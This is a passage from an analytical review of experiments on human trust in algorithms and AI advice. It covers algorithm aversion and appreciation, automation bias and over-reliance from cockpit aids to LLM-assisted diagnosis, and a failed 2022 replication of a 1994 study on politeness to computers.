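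This study partly repeated the 2015 work, with a somewhat different result. Logg and colleagues report that the original participants were indifferent between the model and themselves when they had seen no errors, while the new participants clearly preferred the model. The new result is not evidence for or against the main 2015 finding, because none of the new participants saw the model make mistakes.

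Findings of algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation are compatible because people's preferences depend on whose judgement the machine is compared with, as well as on whether they have seen it make errors. People tend to prefer a machine's estimate to a stranger's, but the preference is weaker when the alternative is their own judgement.

A preference for human advice is harder to interpret when the human is an expert. In a 2006 study by Promberger and Baron, people who imagined being patients followed a recommendation to have an operation more often when it came from a doctor than from a computer. Logg and colleagues point out that nobody knows how much weight a single expert deserves, so it is unclear whether this preference is a mistake. Participants learned little about either adviser, and a doctor may well be better than an unspecified computer.

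In *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) gave participants equal information about an algorithm and a human expert. In the first of their three experiments, 211 British adults imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income and chose between the two advisers. Each adviser offered a return of either 3% or 21%, and each either left the final decision to the participant or made it alone. Across all the combinations, the average choice was 3.75 on a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). This is slightly on the expert's side of the midpoint (d = −0.11), a difference that chance could easily explain.

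Across three experiments with 841 people, using scenarios about money and dating, Schaap and colleagues found little sign that people reject a machine just because it is a machine. Returns and control mattered more. But the decisions were imaginary, and Schaap and colleagues note earlier work which found that a stated preference for human advice does not predict how much people use it. The experiments also concerned a generic algorithm, so they provide some evidence about attitudes in recent years but much less about chatbots.

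The user's own expertise also matters, perhaps because experts discount advice in general rather than algorithms in particular. Logg and colleagues gave the same advice to 70 US national security professionals and 301 members of the public, on questions such as whether Britain would formally start to leave the European Union before July 2017. The professionals discounted advice from both people and algorithms. Lay people gave extra weight to the algorithm and the professionals did not, though this difference between the groups was small (d = 0.23). It still hurt the professionals' accuracy. When both groups received algorithmic advice, the lay people made more accurate forecasts. A professional who ignores a chatbot in 2026 may therefore be discounting it as professionals have always discounted advice from any source.

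### Tasks that seem to need a person

Several researchers have argued that aversion to algorithms depends on the task. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) cites experiments by Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019). They found that people trust algorithms less with subjective tasks, which depend on opinion or intuition (such as recommending jokes), than with objective, measurable ones (such as buying stocks). The explanation is that people think algorithms lack the human abilities that subjective tasks require.

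Longoni and colleagues argued in 2019 that people resist medical AI because they expect it to overlook what is unique about them. Patients could accept that a system is right about most people and still doubt that it is right in their own case. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) lists a remedy that follows from this idea, which is to describe the algorithm as taking individual characteristics into account. Moral decisions seem to raise a related objection. Gogoll and Uhl found in 2018 that people were reluctant to hand them to a machine.

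In Logg and colleagues' dating experiment, people gave more weight to the algorithm than to human advisers, even though attraction is highly subjective. This need not contradict Castelo and colleagues, because participants were predicting somebody else's taste, which has an answer of sorts, and the human advisers were 48 strangers. In the studies where people preferred human recommendations for books, films and jokes, the recommendations came from friends who knew their tastes. "Subjective" therefore covers at least two features of a task, whether it has a right answer and whether it takes personal knowledge of the individual, and one does not determine the other.

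The findings about subjective tasks and medical AI both rest on beliefs about what machines cannot do. Many people have now seen a chatbot write a passable joke or ask about their particular symptoms. If they no longer hold those beliefs, both effects should weaken, even if people still want a human wherever they think a machine falls short. This prediction follows from the proposed explanations and needs testing on the same kinds of task.

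### A small amount of control

In the 2015 experiments, people had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked what would happen if people could change the forecasts a little. They suspected that people dislike an algorithm's rigidity. Someone may believe an algorithm is better on average and still want to step in when it seems wrong about a particular case.

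In the first study of the working version, 288 people predicted 20 school students' percentiles on a maths test. They learned that a statistical model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Of those who could not change the model's forecasts, 32% chose to use it, compared with 76% of those who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% of those who could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts. Those allowed to move forecasts by up to 10 percentiles moved them by only 4.7 on average.

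In later studies in the same paper, letting people adjust forecasts very slightly worked about as well as giving them a lot of control. Being able to adjust forecasts also kept people from losing confidence in the model after it erred. Control may therefore weaken the sensitivity to errors seen in the 2015 experiments as well as the initial reluctance.

In a conceptual replication, Bohlen and colleagues tested the same idea with a new task and a newer type of statistical model. Their 280 online participants predicted hourly bicycle rentals and could choose to use the model, whose predictions were off by about 80 bicycles on average. Of those who could not change its predictions, 51% chose it, compared with 74% of those who could adjust them by up to 50 bicycles. Half of the participants also saw charts of how the model used the weather and the time of day, but the charts did not significantly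 change how many chose it.

The newer study found an effect in the same direction but about half as large, 23 percentage points instead of 44. Almost all of the difference lies in the groups without control. Adjustable models were about equally popular, at 76% in the earlier study and 74% in the newer one, while the share who accepted an unalterable model was 32% in the earlier study and 51% in the newer one. This doesn't establish that people have got used to algorithms, because the studies also differed in other ways. The newer participants were older, with an average age of 37 instead of 22, and came from an online platform. They were also predicting bicycle rentals, and people may be more bothered by judging a student by formula.

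Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 89 effects from 32 experiments on ways of reducing algorithm aversion. The average effect was small, at 0.23. Changing the setting in which people encounter the algorithm had the largest effect, at 0.55. Capogrosso and colleagues suggest telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, or describing the task in more objective terms. For comparison, a standard conversion of the percentages above (the logarithm of the odds ratio times √3/π) gives a d of just over 1 for the 2018 result and 0.55 for the repeat. Control seems to be one of the stronger remedies, though it is useful only where people are averse to algorithms.

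### Experiments with chatbots

Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, ran an experiment at Osaka University in November 2023. The 37 students read 30 Japanese news items, some real, some fake and some a mixture, and estimated what percentage of each was real. They then saw a second estimate and could revise their own. The second estimate came from ChatGPT running GPT-4 for 20 students and from a fellow participant for the other 17.

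The students gave ChatGPT more weight. The estimated difference was 0.18, close to the 0.15 in Logg and colleagues' experiment on guessing a stranger's weight. Accuracy did not justify the difference, since ChatGPT's estimates were about as accurate as the students' own. Most students even said afterwards that humans would do better at this task. This is another case in which people's stated opinions of a machine would have been a poor guide to how they used it.

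The result needs caution because it comes from only 37 people. The researchers also kept values of the measure above 1, which Logg and colleagues counted as 1. A student who first said 50, saw a reference estimate of 52 and moved to 60 would score 5, so a few large reactions to nearby estimates could shift a group's average considerably.

In March 2025, Antoniou found no preference between answers attributed to academic economists and answers attributed to AI chatbots. The 349 British participants judged whether answers to five economics questions were correct, earning 50 pence for each accurate judgement. All of them saw the same answers, but some read that the answers came from economists, some read that they came from chatbots, and a control group read nothing about the source. For the chatbot version, Antoniou had matched the answers to replies from early systems such as ChatGPT-3, Google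 Bard and Claude.

Each participant's score was the number of answers they judged correct minus the number they judged incorrect. Answers attributed to economists scored 0.26 higher than those attributed to chatbots on policy questions and 0.12 lower on questions with a mathematical answer, but neither difference was statistically significant. Naming either source raised scores on the mathematical questions by about one point compared with naming none, so both labels seem to have made the answers more credible.

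Antoniou's experiment found no evidence of aversion, but it could not rule out a moderate one. Antoniou calculated that the experiment had only about a 52% chance of detecting a d of 0.34. The published figures for the policy questions imply a d of about −0.14, with a 95% range from roughly −0.48 to 0.20, which includes a moderate aversion. The data passed Antoniou's equivalence test, but that test treated any difference below 1.5 points as negligible. A 1.5-point difference is at least two thirds of a standard deviation, larger than most of the effects on weight of advice that Logg and colleagues found for algorithm appreciation.

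Studies of text labelled as human or AI writing have had different results. Fu and Hanaki cite a 2022 paper by Longoni and colleagues in which people believed news less when it came from generative AI. Antoniou cites a 2024 study by Buchanan and Hickman in which people who knew whether a human or an AI had written a text were equally sceptical of both. The two studies used different texts and questions, so they cannot establish that acceptance of AI writing has grown.

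The chatbot experiments differ from the older ones in much more than the machine:

| | Dietvorst and colleagues, first experiment | Logg and colleagues, weight guesses | Fu and Hanaki | Antoniou |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Statistical model | Average of people's guesses | GPT-4 | Several early chatbots |
| Alternative | One's own forecasts | Other people's guesses | A fellow student's estimate | Economists' answers |
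| Errors seen first | By half of participants | No | No | No |
| Measure | Choice of forecaster | Weight of advice, limited to 0–1 | Weight of advice, no upper limit | Answers judged correct minus incorrect |
| Participants | 361 | 202 | 37 | 349 |
| Result | Aversion after errors | Appreciation | Appreciation | No clear difference |

### How the chatbot results bear on the older findings

Neither chatbot experiment tested how people respond to seeing a chatbot make mistakes. Fu and Hanaki's students learned the true percentages only after all 30 rounds, and Antoniou's participants got no feedback until the end. Logg and colleagues found algorithm appreciation when people had no such feedback, and even Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to use algorithms willingly in that situation. Fu and Hanaki's result therefore agrees with Logg's 2019 finding but does not test Dietvorst's 2015 finding.

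For each extra day a week that students in Osaka used ChatGPT, they gave about 0.05 less weight to the estimates they saw, including those from fellow students. Fu and Hanaki think that regular users simply had more confidence in their own judgement. These users may also have noticed more of ChatGPT's mistakes, but that would not explain why they gave less weight to other students' estimates.

A proper test would let people watch a chatbot and a human make errors on the same task, then choose between them. It would also need to account for how good the chatbot is. In the 2015 experiments, humans made 13% to 97% more error than the model, and Dietvorst and colleagues said they did not know whether aversion would persist if the gap were much larger. On some tasks, an LLM in 2026 outperforms an ordinary person by more than the model did in any of those experiments.

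Antoniou's comparison of policy and mathematical questions is mostly irrelevant to task dependence. Participants had to say, for example, whether a rent freeze would ease a housing crisis, and an answer counted as correct if at least 70% of academic economists agreed with it. This difficult factual judgement has little in common with recommending a joke, so the lack of a difference between the two kinds of question is almost no evidence about Castelo and colleagues' result. It is even weaker evidence about Longoni and colleagues' patients, who had their own health to think about.

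The evidence on control is indirect. Bohlen and colleagues' replication is recent, but its participants used a statistical model rather than a chatbot. In both chatbot experiments, participants had the final say over their own answers, as chatbot users normally do, since they can edit or ignore the output. If the 2018 finding carries over, this freedom should make people more willing to use chatbots than they were to use a forecasting model they could not adjust, even if their view of machines has not changed. Agents would then be harder for people to accept, because they act before the user can adjust anything.

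The two chatbot experiments loosely fit the older pattern in how algorithms compare with experts. In the Osaka experiment, ChatGPT did better than a fellow student, while in Antoniou's, chatbots and economists came out about even. An algorithm likewise did better than strangers in Logg and colleagues' work and roughly tied with a human expert in Schaap and colleagues' work. In Turel and Kalhan's 2023 tests of unconscious associations, bias against AI was also stronger when the comparison was with experts than with people like oneself. But Antoniou warns that the public may not hold economists in especially high regard, so people might prefer a more trusted expert, such as their own doctor, to the same chatbot.

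## Experiments on over-reliance, from alarms and autopilots to chatbots

Most participants in the aversion experiments had to decide whether to take a machine's advice. In experiments on over-reliance, participants already work with the machine, and researchers count how many of its mistakes the participants miss.

### Missed events and wrong instructions in a simulated cockpit

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared students who flew a simulated aircraft with a computer monitoring its systems to students who flew without one. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives a detailed account of what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took constant attention. At the same time, they had to press a button when a gauge entered a red zone or when their aircraft passed a marker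 on a map. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced these events and recommended a response.

The aid failed at 12 of the 100 events. At six of them it gave no alert, and a student who missed the event made an omission error. At the other six it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, and a student who followed it made a commission error. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and the map were always right.

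Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 (65%) of the six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one person followed none.

They did this even though they underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Researchers could not have predicted this behavior from a questionnaire about their trust.

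The aid also helped the students a lot, which is easy to miss in the published abstract. Aided students gave about 11 more correct responses than unaided students at the 88 events where the aid worked, and about 6 fewer at the 12 where it failed. Their total was 88.67 out of 100, compared with 83.68 for unaided students. The abstract's statement that unaided students out-performed aided ones is therefore true only of the events where the aid failed. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) used the experiment as grounds for alarm about the design of modern cockpits.

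### Twenty minutes with a dependable machine

In a 1993 study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, some participants monitored automation whose reliability stayed constant, and others monitored automation whose reliability varied. After about 20 minutes, the first group was much worse than the second at noticing when the automation failed. But when monitoring was the only task, people noticed failures very efficiently with either kind of automation.

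The participants could evidently detect the failures, so the problem lay in how they divided their attention. Watching a machine that has worked steadily for 20 minutes takes time away from other jobs, so some neglect is reasonable. The word "complacency" makes this sound more like a character flaw than it may be.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this work together with research on automation bias. They concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that practice alone does not remove it. Similarly, they found that training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals. If they are right, neither expertise nor familiarity should protect LLM users.

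The contrast between constant and varying reliability is harder to apply to chatbots. An LLM may be excellent on one topic and poor on the next. This variation should keep users alert, but only if they notice the failures. A user who never notices the false statements in a chatbot's answers will think its reliability is constant.

### Doctors and image-reading software

Machine learning brought over-reliance experiments into medical imaging. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions they were told came from an AI system, 12 of which were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the figure fell to 20% for inexperienced radiologists, 25% for moderately experienced ones and 46% for very experienced ones. Even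 the most experienced group was then wrong more often than right, which fits the 2010 review's conclusion about experts.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested medical experts who judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, they gave up a correct judgement to follow wrong advice. In 29 others, correct advice led them to fix a mistake, so their changes of mind did slightly more harm than good.

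The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the advice was right or agreed with the expert, so it is a poor measure of how often experts give up a correct judgment when the advice is wrong. Time pressure did not change the 7%, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

### Physicians with LLM advice

In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan took part in a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians were offered the original recommendations, while the other half were offered a set in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About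 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Physicians given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for the quality of their diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The flawed recommendations contained errors in only three of the six cases, so if scores on the other three were unaffected, the gap on the flawed cases was about 28 points. Physicians given flawed recommendations also got their first choice of diagnosis right less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%.

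These scores don't translate into a rate of accepted errors, because they also give credit for listing alternatives and planning the next steps. The control groups differ too, since Skitka's had no aid and the one in Pakistan had good advice. The 14-point difference therefore combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice, and separating them would require a third group without ChatGPT. The loss of good advice may be the smaller part, because in a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources.

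Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, came closer to measuring a rate. Each of their 46 physicians, nearly all qualified dermatologists, first answered 16 questions alone. They then saw each question's answer from a system built on Llama-4 Scout, with the sources it cited, and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one physician did worse with the system than without it.

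On 48 occasions, a physician had the right answer and the system had a wrong one. On 17 of them (35%), the physician gave up the right answer. Chanda and colleagues point out that this is far from blind deference, which would have made physicians give way almost every time.

The average combines two very different rates. The physicians also rated whether each cited source supported the system's answer. They abandoned their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought at least one source supported a wrong answer, and in 2 of 25 when they thought none did. The study cannot establish that the citations caused the change of mind, because it did not assign them at random. A physician who already found the answer convincing may have read its sources more generously, despite being told to judge the two separately.

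### Explanations, sources and clarifying questions

Chatbots often give users additional text along with an answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether this text helps people who cannot check the answer themselves. They recruited high school graduates and showed each one eight answers to hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The answers came from the model DeepSeek R1, and half of them were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged to be right or wrong.

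There were five groups of 25 people. The control group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw either the reasoning trace (the text the model generates before it answers), a summary of the trace, an explanation that argued for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
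| Answer and reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support this only weakly. Compared with showing the answer alone, adding the trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. People who read the trace judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same share as people who read the two-sided explanation.

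The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by only 4 points, and the two-sided version lowered it by 7. With about 100 judgements of wrong answers per group, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is about 14 points either way, so chance could easily account for both results.

According to Palod and colleagues' summary, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that explanations made people rely more on an LLM's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the LLM gave sources or when its explanation was visibly inconsistent. Chanda's results don't necessarily contradict the finding about sources, because physicians who saw no support for a wrong answer in its citations almost always resisted it. Sources seem to help when readers can tell that they don't support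 a wrong answer, and to do harm when they appear to support it.

Clarifying questions from a chatbot can make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock that someone could install within a week. The researchers had generated the assistant's replies with LLMs in advance. Two of the three replies broke a stated requirement, for example by proposing installation in two weeks. Half of the participants first answered two questions about their preferences, while the control group went straight to the reply.

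The control group accepted 39% of the flawed replies unchanged. The group that had answered questions accepted 52%, even though the requirements stayed on the screen beside the reply. They also read for an average of 55 seconds, compared with 81 for the control group. They didn't trust the assistant more in general, although they felt it understood them better.

Within that group, people accepted 60% of replies with an error on a topic the assistant had asked about, and 43% of replies with an error on something else. The questions were about preferences, such as whether to install the lock oneself, while the errors were about separate requirements, such as the deadline. Participants seem to have taken questions about one part of a topic as a sign that the assistant had handled all of it.

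Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded how people work when they accept a chatbot's errors, in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*. Their 77 participants used GPT-4 to rank survival equipment, summarise a science article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had told the model to include false information and defend it if challenged. Only the ranking task had a control condition, in which the same people worked without the model.

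In the trip-planning task, people who let many errors through typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who let few errors through copied and pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the pasted text. They also tended to read the task before turning to the chatbot. These are correlations, and knowledgeable people may both read more carefully and spot more errors. The set-up also encouraged reliance, because participants were told to use the model and had too little time to finish comfortably without it.

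### Comparing the rates

The rates below show why we can't compare these results to find out whether over-reliance has risen since the 1990s.

| Experiment | System | Wrong advice accepted | Out of | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka and colleagues | Cockpit monitoring aid | 65% | All wrong instructions | None possible without an aid |
| *Stuck on Suggestions* | Image-reading AI | 7% | All assessments, whether the AI was right or wrong | Experts' own first judgements |
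| Chanda and colleagues | Llama-4 Scout with citations | 35% | Cases where the physician was right and the system wrong | Physicians' own first answers |
| Palod and colleagues | DeepSeek R1 | 54% | All wrong answers | Groups that also saw explanations (47–58%) |
| Zheng and colleagues | Prepared LLM replies | 39% | All flawed replies | Group that first answered questions (52%) |

The participants also differed in how easily they could catch an error. Skitka's students only had to glance at a gauge they knew was accurate, yet they followed nearly two thirds of the wrong instructions. Palod's participants had almost nothing to check against, and their 54% is close to what they would have got by tossing a coin, so it is less surprising than the students' higher figure. These results don't suggest that people are more gullible with chatbots than the students were with a simple cockpit aid.

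### Inattention, persuasion and the cost of checking

A person can make a commission error without looking at any other evidence, or after looking at it and deciding to trust the machine over it. Skitka distinguished these two possibilities in the 1990s and designed later studies to separate them. A third possibility is that the person looks at the right gauge but doesn't take in what it shows.

Inattention is still a large part of the problem with chatbots. After Zheng's participants had finished, the researchers explained each planted error and asked whether they had noticed it. Participants had accepted the faulty paragraph in 92% of the cases where they said they had not noticed the error, but in only 24% of the cases where they said they had. The second figure should have been much higher if people were noticing errors but dropping their objections because the prose was fluent.

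Such reports are unreliable evidence, though, because people may claim afterwards to have seen what someone has just pointed out. For example, when airline pilots in a simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers described how they had made their decisions, they were likely to remember cues that they expected to see but that had not been there.

There is also some evidence of persuasion. In Liu's ranking task, some people who relied heavily on GPT-4 hesitated, questioned the model and then adopted its answer. They were paying attention but still ended the conversation with the wrong ranking. In Palod's experiment, people who found a reasoning trace helpful accepted the answer 87% of the time, while those who found it unhelpful accepted it 36% of the time. Only half of all the answers were right. As with Chanda's citations, the influence could run the other way, since people who have accepted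 an answer may be more inclined to call its reasoning helpful.

Dijkstra's work in the 1990s on arguments from an "expert system" showed that machines could persuade people before LLMs existed. LLMs can also write an argument for the occasion and continue it for as long as the user has doubts.

The effort required to check has changed more clearly. In a pilot study with 21 people, Zheng and colleagues compared errors that a reader could find by rereading the requirements with errors that could be found only by opening a source. Six people found the first kind and one found the second. The numbers are tiny, but the researchers dropped the second kind from their main experiment because hardly anyone would have caught it. Many real chatbot errors are of the second kind, so the main experiment may make people look more vigilant than they are in ordinary use.

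Omission errors probably take even more effort to catch, because no gauge shows what a chatbot has left out. A user who asks for the risks of a contract and gets four of the five would have to read the whole contract to find the fifth. These LLM experiments looked at how people handle false or unsuitable content, but none measured how often people miss something because the LLM omitted it. This leaves no modern result to compare with the omission half of Skitka's 1999 finding.

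### Older remedies and newer systems

Explanations were the main remedy for over-reliance in the machine-learning period, but they had a poor record even before chatbots arrived. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people agree more with an AI system whether or not it was right. In a study by Jabbour and colleagues that *AI Consilium* describes, biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. Kim's result with LLMs is similar. The failure of explanations to protect people from wrong advice is one of the better candidates for a finding that has survived the change of technology, because it has appeared with different machines and quite different kinds of explanation.

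Accountability has been tested less. Mosier and colleagues told some of their airline pilots that they would have to answer for their performance, and this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and made fewer errors. But they may have been more conscientious people, in which case an employer could not produce the same effect with a new rule. None of the LLM experiments here compared participants who were held accountable with participants who were not. The nearest thing is payment for accuracy, which Palod's experiment offered to everyone. It could not help them much, because they had no way to check the answers.

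In an experiment with two-person crews, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Apparently, people can learn to distrust an instruction more easily than they can learn to watch for an event that nobody announces. The crews did no better than people working alone, so adding a second human reviewer may not help catch a machine's mistakes. The physicians in Pakistan were not immune to wrong LLM advice even after 20 hours of training. Both groups had taken the course, so we can't tell from the trial whether it helped.

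Another remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos included this among several "cognitive forcing" techniques, which reduced over-reliance on a pre-LLM system. People tended to dislike them, and Liu and colleagues note that the techniques can also lead people to reject good advice.

We don't yet know whether requiring people to answer before they see the advice reduces over-reliance on LLMs. Chanda's physicians all recorded their own answer first and still gave up a right one 35% of the time when the system was wrong. The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* also began with their own judgement. The step is therefore no guarantee, but without a group that saw the advice immediately, we can't tell how much worse the results would have been. Liu's careful users often made their own outline before they turned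 to GPT-4. That is encouraging, but they chose to do so, and forcing the same step on a hurried user may achieve less.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a newer remedy in a randomised trial, with reasonably good results. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light. The ratings behind the lights came from three LLMs from different families. Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 points higher than the control group, with a 95% range from 1.4 to 13.9.

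The treated physicians got the cues together, so the trial does not show which of them helped. The traffic light is also a second machine that monitors the first, much like the aid in Skitka's cockpit experiment. If the light is usually right, physicians may start to follow it instead of reading the recommendation, and would then miss any error that all three rating models miss. One session of six cases is probably too short for that habit to form. Parasuraman and colleagues saw complacency only after about 20 minutes of steady performance, and a hospital would use such a system for years.

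### When errors become rare

A higher rate of over-reliance need not mean more harm. Suppose a system is wrong in 20% of cases and its users accept half of its errors. Out of 100 cases, 10 errors go uncaught. If a later system is wrong in 2% of cases and users accept 90% of its errors, 1.8 errors per 100 cases go uncaught. Over-reliance has risen from 50% to 90%, but uncaught errors have fallen by more than four fifths. Even if users accepted everything the second system produced, only 2 errors per 100 cases would go uncaught.

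The higher rate does not necessarily mean users have become careless, either. Suppose the 10 errors they caught in the first system were blatant and the 10 they missed were subtle. If its makers remove all of the blatant errors and most of the subtle ones, users who check exactly as before will miss nearly all the errors that remain. An experimenter who compared only the acceptance rates would report a large rise in over-reliance and might blame complacency.

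Palod and colleagues' measure of false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, is less open to this mistake. If users accept every right answer in both examples, false trust is 10 in 90 (11%) for the first system and 1.8 in 99.8 (just under 2%) for the second. But it has the opposite weakness. It falls whenever the machine improves, even if users have stopped checking altogether, so a study needs both measures to describe what has changed.

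Skitka's cockpit data allow a similar calculation with real people. The aid added about 0.13 right responses for each event at which it worked and removed about 0.52 for each event at which it failed. On those figures, it would have stopped being useful once it failed at about one event in five. It actually failed at 12 in 100. The calculation assumes that the students would have behaved the same way with a worse aid, which they might not have. But it shows how an aid can cause many errors and still leave its users better off.

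The second system can do more harm overall even with fewer uncaught errors per 100 cases. If people hand it more than five and a half times as many cases, the total number of uncaught errors will rise. The remaining errors may also be worse, because a wrong dose that looks plausible can do more damage than several absurd ones that a nurse would notice.

If a system errs 2% of the time, an experimenter needs about 5,000 decisions to observe 100 that involve wrong advice. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial of about that size, in which pathologists read samples with and without an image-reading AI. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%). The trial recorded harm from a pathologist adopting a wrong prediction in 12 observations, which is about 0.2% of the total and a tenth of the AI's errors.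 The share of errors that pathologists accepted could be higher, since some pathologists may have been wrong on the same samples without the AI.

Most of the LLM experiments, by contrast, made errors common. Half of the answers in Palod's study were wrong, as were half of the altered recommendations in Pakistan and two thirds of the replies in Zheng's study. Palod and colleagues chose this rate because people who trust a nearly perfect system are right most of the time whether or not they think about its answers. But participants who see several errors in half an hour may become suspicious in a way that users of a good chatbot do not. If Parasuraman's finding about steady reliability holds for LLMs, people will accept a larger share of errors at home than they did in these experiments, and these acceptance rates will be too low to use in the calculation for a system that is nearly always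 right.

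## Experiments repeated years later or run on several generations at once

The LLM experiments on aversion and over-reliance differ from the older ones in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of time. Rerunning an old experiment from its original script comes closer to isolating it, as does giving similar people the same task with different machines.

### A 1994 experiment on politeness, rerun in 2022

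People tend to soften their opinion of someone who asks for it directly. A teacher who asks "How did I do?" usually hears something kinder than a colleague who asks how the teacher did. In 1994, Nass, Steuer and Tauber reported that people make the same allowance for computers, and this became a founding result for the theory that people respond to computers socially. Heyselaar repeated the experiment in 2022 with 132 people at Radboud University in the Netherlands. The script came from the original team's fuller 1999 report, *Are people polite to computers?*

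Each participant sat alone at a desktop computer for a lesson of 20 facts about American culture. One was that 43% of American teenagers kiss on the first date. Participants rated how much they already knew about each fact and believed that the computer used their knowledge to choose facts from a set of 1,000, but everyone got the same 20. They then took a 12-question test. After each question, the computer displayed praise for its own teaching, which made it obvious that participants were expected to say it had taught well. At the end, it showed everyone a score of 8, regardless of their answers.

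Participants then gave 21 ratings of the lesson and the scoring, using adjectives such as "helpful" and "fair" on a nine-point scale. The groups differed only in where they did this. Some stayed at the same computer, and others moved to an identical one in the next room. The program used no voice or pictures, and its text said "this computer" instead of "I".

In the original study, Stanford students who gave their ratings on the computer that had taught them gave an average of 5.6, while those who used another computer gave 4.5. In the repeat, both groups averaged 5.7. The original test statistic implies a d of about 1.6, where a positive d means higher ratings on the teaching computer. The repeat gave a d of −0.03.

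Another sign of politeness was missing from the Dutch results. The original team expected people who tell white lies to give more uniform answers, and their students' ratings did vary less on the same computer (a spread of 2.0) than on the other one (2.5). The Dutch spreads were 2.2 on the same computer and 2.1 on the other.

### Why the politeness might have disappeared

The original experiment had about 10 people in each group. With groups that small, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if d is about 1.3, roughly three times the appreciation that Logg and colleagues found when people guessed a stranger's weight. If the true d were 0.5, the experiment would detect it less than one time in five. It would also exaggerate the effect whenever it detected it, because the observed d must reach about 0.94 to be statistically significant. Even if people were polite, the 1994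 figure is therefore a poor guide to how polite they were.

It is harder to believe that the effect never existed. The 95% range for d runs from roughly 0.6 to 2.6 in the original and from about −0.4 to 0.3 in the repeat, so the two don't overlap. *Are people polite to computers?* reports that the original team also found the effect in a second experiment, in which 30 people used computers that spoke. Two successes from one team are weaker evidence than two from independent teams, though, because a laboratory can run several small experiments and publish only the ones that worked.

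The preprint *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* gives some evidence that the effect faded. It found a social response to computers among older adults, particularly those aged 43 to 51, but none among adults aged 18 to 29. A student who was 20 in 1994 turned 50 in 2024, so the people who still respond belong to roughly the same generation as the original participants. The preprint attributes the difference to younger people having grown used to social cues from computers. But the difference may come from age rather than from growing up without such computers, since people in their late forties might have responded this way in any decade. And if unfamiliarity is the cause, people over 51 should respond at least as strongly as those aged 43 to 51.

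The repeat also took place in another country, where a lesson on American teenagers may not mean quite the same thing, and used a different model of computer. Heyselaar adds that people now tend to assume computers are connected. Participants may have thought that the first computer could access what they typed into the second, and so been polite on both.

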